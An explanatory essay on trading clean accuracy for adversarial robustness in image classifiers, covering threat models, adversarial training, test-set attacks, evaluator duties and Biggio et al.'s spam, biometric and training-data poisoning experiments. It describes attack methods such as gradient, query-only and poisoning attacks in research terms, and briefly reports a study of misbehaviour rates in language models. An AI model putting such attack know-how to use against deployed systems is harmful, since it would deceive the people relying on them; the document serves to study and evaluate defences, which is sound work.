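# Trading accuracy on expected inputs for robustness to one class of adversarial inputs

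## Accuracy, robustness and the evaluator's task

An adversarial input is designed to make a machine learning model make a mistake. The strongest defences against such inputs tend to make the model less accurate on ordinary ones. For example, an image classifier that resists tampered photographs will usually mislabel more untampered ones. Whoever decides whether to deploy a defence has to weigh the loss on ordinary inputs against the gain on adversarial ones. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sets out two duties for an evaluator who faces this choice. Both duties draw on ideas from statistics and computer security.

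### Distributions and test sets

The classifier sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, including aeroplanes, cats, frogs and trucks. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 that researchers have used as a benchmark for more than a decade. Researchers train a model on 50,000 of them and hold out the other 10,000 as a test set. Every photograph is correctly labelled, so anyone can count how many of the 10,000 the model gets right.

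That count is useful for predicting how the model will do on new photographs, but the prediction depends on an assumption about where inputs come from. A data distribution assigns a probability to each possible input together with its correct label. The usual assumption is that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d."), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. If users' photographs also come from that distribution, the test result applies to them, within chance variation. For a model with an accuracy near 94%, that variation is about half a percentage point either way on a test set of 10,000. If users instead send dim frames from a traffic camera, the test result is of little use for predicting the model's accuracy on them.

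An attacker can deliberately break the assumption that inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training set. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes two ways to do this. The attacker may send unusual inputs from outside that distribution, such as a stop sign with stickers on it. Or the attacker may find one input that the model gets wrong and send it every time, so that the inputs are no longer independent. High accuracy can then offer little protection, because a model that errs on only one photograph in a hundred will err every time for an attacker who has found that photograph. The attacker can find it by submitting ordinary, unaltered photographs until the model gets one wrong, which is called a test-set attack.

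The distribution that matters in deployment may differ from the one the test set was drawn from. The expected distribution is the mix of ordinary and hostile inputs that the people responsible for a deployed system expect it to receive. The attack share is the fraction of those inputs that comes from attackers.

### Broad and narrow senses of "adversarial"

Researchers use the word "adversarial" in a broad and a narrow sense, and the difference affects what they can claim for a defence. The narrow sense is the older one in deep learning. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy applied the term to dataset examples that an attacker has altered slightly, choosing the change to do as much harm as possible. The US standards institute NIST (2025) similarly defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample" that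 makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave.

In the broad sense, an adversarial input is any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. It need not be a small change to an existing input, or a change at all. This definition comes from OpenAI's blog post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017). The EU's AI Act has similar wording, requiring makers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" (European Commission, *Article 15* page).

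Goodfellow's lecture includes a good test case, a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag that a leading vision model tagged only as "material". Nobody had altered a pixel, so the picture isn't adversarial in the narrow sense, but Goodfellow had looked for a strange setting that would fool the model and so counted it as adversarial. Goodfellow also noted that an adversarial input in the broad sense may fail to fool the model. If only successful attacks counted, the error rate on adversarial inputs would be 100% by definition and useless for comparing models.

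Gilmer and colleagues adopted the broad sense because they held that what matters is who supplied the input. Few defences address everything this sense covers. Each defence has an attack class, the set of adversarial inputs it is claimed to withstand. Ordinary photographs with small changes made to them are one such class.

### A budget for small changes

To study small changes, researchers need a measure of size. A CIFAR-10 photograph is a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. A perturbation, written δ, is a list of 3,072 amounts that the attacker adds to those numbers. The max-norm of a perturbation is its largest single entry, ignoring the sign:

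$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|$$

A perturbation budget is a ceiling on this size. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, with colour values rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1. On the original scale, an attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each in whichever direction does the most damage, but none by more than 8.

The budget keeps changes small enough that an altered photograph of a frog should still look like a frog, so an experimenter can reuse the original label without asking a person to check the image. But the budget is a crude model of human vision. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer, yet for most images it counts as a large perturbation in this norm and related norms.

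### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Write *f* for the classifier, *x*ᵢ for the *i*-th test photograph, *y*ᵢ for its correct label and *n* for the number of photographs. The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

In words: score one point for every test photograph that the model labels correctly, and divide the points by the number of photographs.

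$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i\big]$$

Here Δ is the set of permitted perturbations, such as all those within 8/255. For each photograph, the evaluator finds the permitted change that worsens the model's prediction most, scores one point only if the model still gives the correct label, and divides as before. Δ includes making no change, so a photograph that the model already gets wrong earns no point, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

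*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 98 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers at this budget. The most robust of them has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Out of 10,000 test photographs, the model labels about 9,360 correctly without an attack, and an attacker can make it mislabel about 1,830 of those.

Robust accuracy is an average over photographs that the attacker did not choose, assuming the worst permitted change to each one. An attacker who can choose the starting photograph can therefore succeed more often than you would expect from that average.

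Measured robust accuracy is an estimate, and it errs on the high side. If colour values change in whole-number steps, the budget allows up to 17 to the power of 3,072 perturbations of one photograph, too many to try. Experimenters instead run attack programs and count the photographs that the model still classifies correctly. A stronger attack might cause more errors, which is why *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes such results as upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. Its public leaderboard uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the photographs that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

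An evaluator needs an undefended baseline, a comparable model without the defence, to measure how much the defence reduces clean accuracy. The defended model's clean and robust accuracy alone don't show this. The reduction is the baseline's clean accuracy minus the defended model's, in percentage points. The clean accuracy of Bunzel's most robust model is 5.90 points below that of the best undefended model on record, but the two models also differ in architecture, so the defence may not account for the whole gap.

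### What the attacker knows and may do

A robust accuracy figure means little without a statement of whom the model is supposed to resist, which security engineers call a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For the CIFAR-10 figures above, the attacker aims to cause any wrong label, knows everything about the model, and may only alter a given photograph within the budget.

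An attacker's knowledge of the model makes a large practical difference. With full ("white-box") access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value would increase the model's error, and how steeply. With query-only access, one form of "black-box" attack, the attacker can submit photographs and read the answers. This is a weaker position, but attacks can still succeed, and according to NIST, recent query-only attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also build a substitute model, attack it with full access, and try the resulting images on the real target.

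An adaptive attack is one whose designer knows the defence and sets out to defeat it. Some defences happen to scramble the gradient, so standard attack programs fail even though the harmful perturbations still exist. An attacker who understands this can find them by querying the model or using a substitute model. Carlini and colleagues considered tests against attackers who are unaware of the defence to be of very limited use. Past failures help explain this view, as Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that later work had shown to be weaker than first reported.

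### Adversarial training

Most of the robust models in this literature owe their robustness to adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked versions of its training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the procedure its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

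The symbol θ is the model's adjustable parameters, and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. In the maximisation, the attacker takes a photograph *x* with label *y* and finds the permitted perturbation that makes the loss as large as possible. The 𝔼 averages that worst loss over photographs from the data distribution 𝒟. In the minimisation, the defender chooses parameters that make this average as small as possible. Without the inner maximisation, the formula would describe ordinary training.

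The computer alternates between the two problems. It takes a batch of training photographs and moves each to a random point within the budget. It then computes the gradient, shifts every colour value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. After several such steps, it updates the parameters on the attacked photographs, with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 (on the scale from 0 to 255), so each update took about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies updating on the worst-case photographs, but only under smoothness conditions that neural networks do not quite meet. In the experiments, the worst-case loss still fell steadily.

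In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", a large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Small networks could do much worse after adversarial training, and some gave every input the same label. Adversarial training optimises for a single set of allowed perturbations, Δ, which whoever runs it has to choose beforehand.

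### The two duties

Justin Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow, David Andersen and George Dahl of Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, wrote *Motivating the Rules of the Game* with Ryan Adams of Princeton University. They criticised what they called the "perturbation defense" literature, papers that claim to improve security but consider only attackers under unrealistically tight restrictions. They cited about seventy papers and found that well over fifty shared the same unstated rules, under which the attacker receives a random example from the data distribution and may change it only within a fixed budget. They did not criticise people who study small perturbations for other reasons, such as better generalisation, or the older research on spam and malware filters. Goodfellow had also co-written the 2014 paper that proposed the budgeted game. The critics wrote that he and his co-authors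 had meant it as a toy problem and had hoped that solutions would carry over to other settings.

A realistic restriction on an attacker might be that an altered picture must keep its content, but no known formula can decide whether it has. In a passage on how to measure security better, Gilmer and colleagues wrote that even with such a formula, evaluators would still have to "carefully define what the expected distribution of inputs at test time is" and justify giving up performance on one data distribution for more robustness to one class of adversarial inputs.

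Suppose a company is considering the most robust classifier in Bunzel's survey. To meet the first duty, its evaluator has to say whether the model will sort holiday pictures for customers who have no reason to cheat, or screen uploads from people, some of whom are trying to get past it. To meet the second, the evaluator has to explain why the company should accept about six more errors per hundred ordinary photographs, if that is the difference, in exchange for a model that better withstands changes of up to 8/255 per colour value.

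The evaluator first describes the inputs that the system will receive, then specifies the attack class and the threat model. Next, the evaluator measures clean accuracy, and robust accuracy under adaptive attacks, for both the defended model and an undefended baseline. If the defence lowers clean accuracy, the evaluator looks for a way to avoid the loss before deciding whether the trade is worth making and recording the reasons.

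## Why lost accuracy needs a justification

It is tempting to treat accuracy on ordinary inputs as a matter of quality, and robustness as a matter of security. A company worried about attackers would then only have to ask how much quality it could afford to lose. Gilmer and colleagues argued that the two don't separate so neatly, because an attacker can also exploit ordinary errors. Their argument has four steps:

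1. An attacker who wants a classifier to err need not perturb anything. An ordinary input that the classifier already gets wrong will do.
2. Every classifier with some test error will therefore eventually fall to the test-set attack.
3. Many defences against small perturbations raise the test error.
4. Those defences therefore make the test-set attack easier, and anyone who proposes one has to explain why the gain elsewhere is worth it.

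To support the claim that attackers need not perturb anything, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes indistinguishable from the original. They found none, but they did find people fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that judges whether a photograph contains a hot dog. Users, presumably with no expertise in machine learning and no access to the model, tried things until something worked and posted the app's mistakes on Twitter, including a granola bar and a traffic cone. A blog review of the paper, Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), concluded that the first threat to plan for is "an army of internet trolls", ahead of any sophisticated adversary.

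For the claim that defences raise test error, Gilmer and colleagues cited eleven papers, including the one by Mądry and colleagues on adversarial training.

From this argument they concluded that we should assume a system becomes less secure when its test error rises. This rule goes further than the argument, which shows only that one attack becomes easier. The whole system might still gain more security against other attacks than it loses against this one. The rule is therefore best read as a presumption that the defender has to rebut.

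### The stop sign

Papers on small perturbations often open with an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car's classifier misreads it and the car drives into the junction. Gilmer and colleagues asked what someone with that goal would do. They could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of a different sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, while a subtle alteration takes effort and expertise and may fail on the system in the car.

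A car also has to cope with blown-down signs, missing signs, and pedestrians wearing T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Its designers therefore need a control system that stays safe when the sign classifier is wrong. If they switched to a classifier that resists imperceptible changes but misreads more unaltered signs, every car would be exposed to the extra errors at every junction. The benefit would arise only where an attacker had chosen the most laborious method available. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that such a classifier did not seem obviously desirable.

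### How many tries the attacker needs

Let *r* be the error rate on ordinary inputs, which is one minus the clean accuracy. If an attacker draws each try independently from the distribution on which *r* was measured, finding an error takes 1/*r* tries on average. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, so the average is about 200 tries. The most robust model has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, so the average is about 16. These two models differ in more than the defence, so Mądry and colleagues' large network gives a closer comparison. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, which cuts the average from about 21 tries to about 8.

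An attacker with a limited number of tries cares more about the chance of succeeding within them. All *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

$$P(\text{at least one error in } n \text{ tries}) = 1 - (1 - r)^n$$

| Tries | Success at 99.5% clean accuracy | Success at 93.6% clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 48.4% |
| 50 | 22.2% | 96.3% |
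| 200 | 63.3% | over 99.9% |

The gap matters most to an attacker with few tries. If a website bans users after ten failed uploads, an attacker has about a one in twenty chance of succeeding against the more accurate model and nearly an even chance against the less accurate one.

The formula assumes that tries are independent, but they may not be, for several reasons. Working through a fixed test set without repeats makes little difference. With 50 errors among 10,000 photographs, the average falls from 200 tries to 196. Submitting near-duplicates makes a much bigger difference. If a classifier reads one frame of a video correctly, it will probably read the next one correctly too, so a hundred frames may be worth only a few independent tries. An attacker who learns from the answers or seeks out odd pictures can find an error sooner than the formula predicts, because the chance of an error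 on each try is then higher than *r*.

The attacker may also need a particular wrong answer. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, suggested dividing *r* by the number of classes as a rough correction. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the two averages rise to about 2,000 and 156 tries. A speech recogniser that outputs whole sentences has so many possible answers that the test-set attack is no longer very effective, even without a defence.

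Repeated attempts can also be dangerous for the attacker. Goodfellow described a guarded entrance where a camera checks faces against a list of people allowed in. An intruder who turns up repeatedly in different patterned glasses risks arrest. But if the face recognition system is on sale, the intruder can buy a copy, search for its errors at home and turn up only once.

### Errors that random testing misses

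A low error rate does not always make a system safe, though the 1/*r* calculation might suggest that a low enough one does. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a counterexample in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as *Adversarial Spheres*. In their artificial dataset, each input is a point in 500-dimensional space. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier has to determine which sphere a point is on.

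A neural network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. But a search that started from random points and followed the network's gradient did find errors. The search stayed on the sphere, so the correct answer could not change. From a typical point on the inner sphere, the nearest error found was about 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

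In *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, Gilmer and colleagues described this result as reliably finding errors at a test error rate below one in a hundred million. Twenty million error-free tests can't establish a rate that low. However, the spheres experiments also included a simpler network whose error rate the researchers could estimate from its formula, and the estimate for one version was near 10⁻²⁰. That network separates the spheres with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that has 500 axes. After training on a million points, 325 of the axes had the wrong length. These errors cancel out on a typical point, but an attacker can move the point along the badly fitted axes so that they no longer do.

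The paper also proves a limit that holds for any classifier on this dataset. If the classifier errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance *d* from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of dimensions, and a share μ of a bell curve lies more than Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) standard deviations above the mean. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of one in a hundred gives a distance of about 0.10, and one in a million gives about 0.21. Cutting the errors ten-thousandfold only doubles the distance because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a small cap of errors around one pole reaches almost to the equator.

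The limit applies only to classifiers that make some errors. With unlimited training data, the simpler network learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that gives a near-perfect robust classifier on the same kind of data from a modest number of samples.

The evidence suggests that the same limit does not hold for photographs. If it did, a defence that raised test error would usually bring errors closer to ordinary images, and the case against lost accuracy would be much stronger. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues checked MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. For a real network with 0.7% error, the average distance was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would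 therefore allow much more robustness at about the same test error.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found the same for CIFAR-10. They looked for a region containing about 5% of the images that would grow as little as possible when they added every image within 8/255 of it. The best region grew to only 6.3%. A classifier that erred only on the original region would have a robust accuracy of about 93.7%, against 75.28% for the most robust model in Bunzel's survey. Nobody knows whether a training procedure could find such a classifier, but the distribution of the images doesn't rule it out.

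One version of the spheres idea does apply to photographs, and it concerns errors on noisy images. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) began with a classifier whose boundary is a flat plane. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each colour value of a CIFAR-10 photograph. If the classifier gets 1% of these noisy copies wrong, it must also get some image wrong that is only about 0.23 away from the original. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far. Real networks came close to this prediction on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Adversarial training reduced the errors in noise and moved the nearest errors further away, but it is also known to lower accuracy on clean images.

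An evaluator therefore can't conclude from a drop in clean accuracy that small perturbations have become more dangerous. For photographs, they often become less dangerous as clean accuracy falls. But the spheres example shows that an attacker who can search can still find errors when the error rate is too small to measure by random testing.

### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about test error, and *Motivating the Rules of the Game* presents his view in a separate subsection. He pointed out that the test sets in academic benchmarks do not necessarily resemble the conditions in which anyone will deploy a model.

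Goodfellow's co-authors had suggested that a classifier that makes errors over a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that volume is mostly irrelevant. For security, he asked instead whether the errors are easy to find, whether an attacker can repeat them at will, and whether many models share them, so that an attack prepared on one works on another. His example was the fast gradient sign method, which changes every colour value by the same fixed amount, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient. This gives an attacker a direct way to find one altered image for each photograph. Together these images have zero volume, yet most undefended models misclassify each one with very high probability.

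Goodfellow worked out the importance of repetition the following year. Suppose an attacker may submit *m* inputs, looks for one error and then sends it every time. The model's error rate over the whole attack is

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

With 10,000 submissions, this comes to 98.0% for the model with 99.5% clean accuracy and 99.8% for the one with 93.6%. The six extra points of clean accuracy, which made a large difference against ten tries, now lower the figure by less than two points. To hold the attacker to a 5% error rate, the model's ordinary error rate would have to be about one in 10,000. Goodfellow thought this was out of reach for many tasks because some of their inputs are inherently ambiguous.

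He concluded that any model that stays fixed after deployment is a "sitting duck", even with better accuracy or adversarial training. As a toy alternative, he proposed a classifier that remembers every input and refuses to answer repeats. This would stop an attacker from reusing an error, but it would also refuse innocent repeats, such as when two customers send the same email, and an attacker could evade it by varying the input slightly. He also suggested limiting how many queries each user can make.

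Goodfellow did not deny that many defences slightly help the test-set attacker, but he disagreed about how much weight that deserves. Judging by the arithmetic, the answer seems to depend on the attacker. If tries are few and difficult, and the attacker has nothing better than ordinary inputs, a rise in test error can turn a poor chance of success into a good one, and the presumption of Gilmer and colleagues is sound. The difference in test error hardly matters when tries are easy and a single error can be reused, because the defended and undefended models both fail. An attacker with few tries may also have a similar model and use it to prepare a perturbed image that fools most undefended classifiers. A robust model could well be safer against that attacker, despite its lower clean accuracy.

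Both sides ask much the same of an evaluator. Beyond the two duties, Gilmer and colleagues wanted defence papers to state how much each kind of mistake matters. Goodfellow wanted the trade-off to be based on an approximation of real deployment conditions. He thought that in most cases it is too optimistic to assume an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume one always is.

His example was adversarial logit pairing, a defence that trains a model to give similar scores to a clean image and its attacked version. In an evaluation he carried out with Harini Kannan and Alexey Kurakin, this model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. The comparison relied on a ten-step attack. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran up to 1,000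 steps against the released ImageNet model. Its accuracy under attack fell to 0.6%, compared with the 27.9% the developers had reported. The developers acknowledged the result but replied that their figures came from different, unreleased models. If the released model is representative, the defence gains almost nothing against that attack, and no frequency of attack would justify the accuracy it loses on clean images.

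### When attacks are rare and cheap

Carlini and colleagues wrote that any decrease in clean accuracy may be unacceptable if an attack is very unlikely and an error on an attacked input would do little harm. Both conditions matter, since an attack on the lock of a secure building might be rare but harmful enough to justify a less accurate lock. Ordinary errors also differ in how much harm they do. For a spam filter, losing an important email is worse than letting an advertisement through.

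It's also easy to mistake how common attacks are in general for how common the attack a defence targets is. Attackers are common in network intrusion detection, where software watches for hostile traffic. But according to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), they lack access to a deployed detector's gradients, and there is no concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients to evade one. The practical attacks are simple changes that need no knowledge of the model. A defence that lowers accuracy to resist gradient-based perturbations would then protect against something that hardly happens.

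*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) raises similar doubts about attacks reported as "real-world". It draws mainly on a public collection of case studies kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. In some cases, academics carried out the attack without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goals. Public collections contain only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, so they are weak evidence that attacks are rare. An evaluator should still ask for some evidence that attacks are not rare.

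### Robustness without an attacker

Some people want robust models for reasons unrelated to security. Carlini and colleagues gave two: testing how a system behaves in the worst case, and comparing machines with people.

Worst-case testing can find rare failures that random testing would probably miss. If a system fails once in a billion uses, a million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search might find it quickly. If a powerful search finds no failures, that is strong evidence that no chance event of the kind it covers will cause one either. This reason for worst-case testing doesn't depend on a real attacker existing, because the tester plays that role.

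Without an attacker, nobody is looking for the easiest way to cause an error, so the test-set attack is no longer an objection. Lost accuracy is still a drawback, but it now has to be justified by a gain in reliability. In the spheres experiments, which involved no attacker, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues started a network from a perfect solution and continued training it. Its average loss improved while its worst-case loss grew rapidly, and errors reappeared within 1,000 training steps. A designer might reasonably give up some average performance to prevent that, but the worst case has to be one that matters. For a car's camera, fog and fallen signs are more relevant than a pattern of changes that nature is unlikely to produce. Ford and colleagues therefore recommended that anyone proposing a defence also test it on noisy, blurred and otherwise corrupted images.

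A company can test its existing classifier for worst-case failures without losing any accuracy. It loses accuracy only if it then retrains or replaces the model, and it may prefer to handle the failures elsewhere in the system.

An attacker can often reduce a highly accurate classifier to guessing with changes that would not mislead a person, which suggests that the classifier recognises objects differently from people. (People do seem vulnerable to some adversarial images when they see them only briefly.) Carlini and colleagues treated robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary performance. By that measure, a less accurate but more robust model can be a useful scientific result even if nobody should deploy it. *Position* (2025) reports that progress on robustness has been slow even for small perturbations, and argues that the same research on language models is harder still.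 But people recognise both clean and altered pictures, so a model that gains accuracy on altered pictures by losing it on clean ones has not clearly become more like them.

An evaluator with either motive still has to specify the attack. Carlini and colleagues asked for a threat model even where security is not the aim, because without one nobody can say what result would disprove a claim of robustness. The threat model has to describe the disturbances the system might meet if the aim is worst-case testing, or changes that leave a person's answer the same if the aim is a comparison with people.

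## Describing the inputs the system is expected to receive

To test a classifier on the inputs it is expected to receive, an evaluator has to turn a description such as "mostly honest customers, with a few spammers" into a procedure that produces test inputs in stated proportions. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) describes such a procedure for systems that separate legitimate from malicious inputs, such as spam filters and fingerprint readers.

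### Building the mix

The evaluator starts with the class frequencies, written p(Y). An input's class Y is either L, for legitimate, or M, for malicious. For a spam filter, the frequencies might be one third and two thirds. Next, the evaluator sets the probability that someone has manipulated an input of each class. This is p(A = T | Y), where A is T (true) for a manipulated input and F (false) for an untouched one. Malicious inputs are not always manipulated, since a spammer who makes no effort to get past the filter sends email that is malicious but untouched. Finally, each class needs one distribution for its untouched inputs and another for its manipulated ones. If X is the input as the classifier reads it, these combine as

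$$p(X \mid Y) = p(X \mid Y, A{=}T)\,p(A{=}T \mid Y) + p(X \mid Y, A{=}F)\,p(A{=}F \mid Y)$$

An email's frequency within its class is a weighted average of its frequency among the manipulated emails in that class and its frequency among the untouched ones. The weights are the shares of the class that are manipulated and untouched.

Biggio and colleagues assume that the part the attacker leaves untouched has the same distribution as the data the designers have already collected. Only the parts the attacker affects have to change.

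The share of all inputs that someone has manipulated follows from the class frequencies. If two thirds of emails are spam, spammers manipulate 30% of the spam, and nobody manipulates legitimate email, then one email in five is manipulated. This equals the attack share if only manipulated emails count as attacks. A test-set attacker manipulates nothing but still sends a different mix of inputs than ordinary customers do, so an evaluator who expects such an attacker should put its submissions in the A = T part.

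To draw a test set, a computer repeats three steps for each input:

1. It picks a class at random, according to the class frequencies.
2. It decides at random whether the input is manipulated, using the probability for that class.
3. It draws an input from the matching distribution, or from a pool of examples if nobody can write the distribution down.

The pools of untouched inputs come from the collected data. The evaluator fills the pools of manipulated inputs by running an attack program or any other simulation of the attacker. The computer draws examples with replacement, so the test set can be as large as the evaluator likes, but it may contain few distinct attacks. If the program alters each malicious example in one fixed way, it can produce no more distinct attacks than there are malicious examples, and one of the paper's datasets had only 205 malicious examples.

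### Eight spam filters

For their main example, Biggio and colleagues used TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate emails and 50,199 spam emails. They took the first 20,000 in order of arrival, trained filters on the first 10,000 and tested them on the next 10,000. A random split would have let the filters learn from emails that arrived after some of the test emails.

Each filter had a weighted list of words. It added up the weights of the listed words that occurred in an email, plus a constant, and treated the email as legitimate if the total was below zero. The researchers compared eight filters, one for each combination of training method (support vector machine or logistic regression) and list length (1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words).

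The simulated spammer knew every weight and could change up to a set number of words per email, either by inserting words typical of legitimate email or by disguising words typical of spam. The spammer's best strategy is to go through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring the sign, and make every change that lowers the total until the limit is reached. The researchers applied these changes to the filter's record of which words occur, without rewriting the emails, so the experiment does not show whether the altered emails would still work as advertisements.

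The class frequencies stayed the same, and the spammer manipulated every spam email in the test (p(A = T | M) = 1) but none of the legitimate ones.

Because losing legitimate email is the costlier error, the researchers scored the filters only at settings that lose little of it. A stricter setting catches more spam (the true-positive rate, TP) but also discards more legitimate email (the false-positive rate, FP). The score is the area under the curve that relates the two rates, up to a false-positive rate of 10%:

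$$\text{AUC}_{10\%} = \int_0^{0.1} \text{TP}(\text{FP})\; d\text{FP}$$

A perfect filter scores 0.1, and a filter that catches no spam at any of these settings scores zero.

Without an attack, the eight filters performed very similarly, so a designer could have picked any of them. As the number of changed words grew, their scores fell at very different rates. All eight scores reached zero between 30 and 50 changed words, when all the spam got through. The logistic regression filter with 20,000 words clearly scored highest at every level of attack. Choosing it did not reduce accuracy in the absence of an attack, so in this case the designer did not have to trade accuracy for robustness.

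The same results cover attacks in which spammers manipulate only some of their emails. The legitimate emails are the same in every test, so the score for a partial attack is a weighted average of the scores for no attack and a full attack. Suppose a filter scores 0.09 with no attack and zero when spammers change 50 words in every email they send. If they change only a fifth of their emails this way, the filter scores four fifths of 0.09, or 0.072.

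### Attacks on fingerprints and on training data

The second example was a system that checks both a face and a fingerprint. At a setting that accepted 90% of genuine users, it wrongly accepted 0.1% of impostors. A perfect copy of the user's face raised an impostor's chance of being accepted to 10%, and a perfect copy of the fingerprint raised it to about 70%. One good fake was often enough to fool the system, although many people had believed that checking two traits made a system harder to fool. Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that assuming perfect fakes may be too pessimistic.

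The mixture formula shows how much that assumption matters. If one impostor in a hundred has a perfect fingerprint copy, the system wrongly accepts about 0.8% of impostors overall. That is far below 70%, but eight times the rate without fakes.

In the third example, a program learned what normal network traffic looks like and raised an alarm at anything else. The attacker slipped packets into its training data so that it would accept similar ones later. The designer had to choose how closely the program should fit individual training examples. A close fit was slightly more accurate without an attack, but it became worse than a looser fit once the attacker controlled about 1% of the training data. With the looser fit, performance hardly changed until the attacker's share passed 30%. The better choice therefore depends on whether an attacker could realistically supply more than 1% of the data.

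### Sources of ordinary inputs

The unmodified inputs in the mix can come from a benchmark test set, public logs or a sample of the system's own traffic.

Benchmarks have checked labels and let researchers compare their results, but they rarely resemble any particular system's inputs. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compared controlled datasets, whose creators had introduced known changes, with real-world datasets. Real-world datasets contain several kinds of change at once, some of which may go unnoticed. Large pretrained models did well on the controlled datasets but were often less effective on the real-world ones.

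Public logs contain real requests, but only from people who were willing to share them. WildChat contains a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, from users who got free access in return for consenting to publication. The research institute Ai2, which hosts the collection, warns that these users were mostly developers or people connected with IT, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations they would avoid on a site that requires registration. Most conversations in such collections are private exchanges between one person and one model. *@GrokSet* (2026) adds conversations from a public social network, where other people can join in, provoke the model and react to its answers.

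Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, measured how far WildChat differs from live traffic. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with those in real ChatGPT use. For three of the models, the WildChat rates were off by a factor of about three on average, which is accurate enough to separate rare failures from common ones, though 5% of the predictions were off by more than a factor of about eleven. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure related to tool use or long tasks. WildChat contains little of either, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

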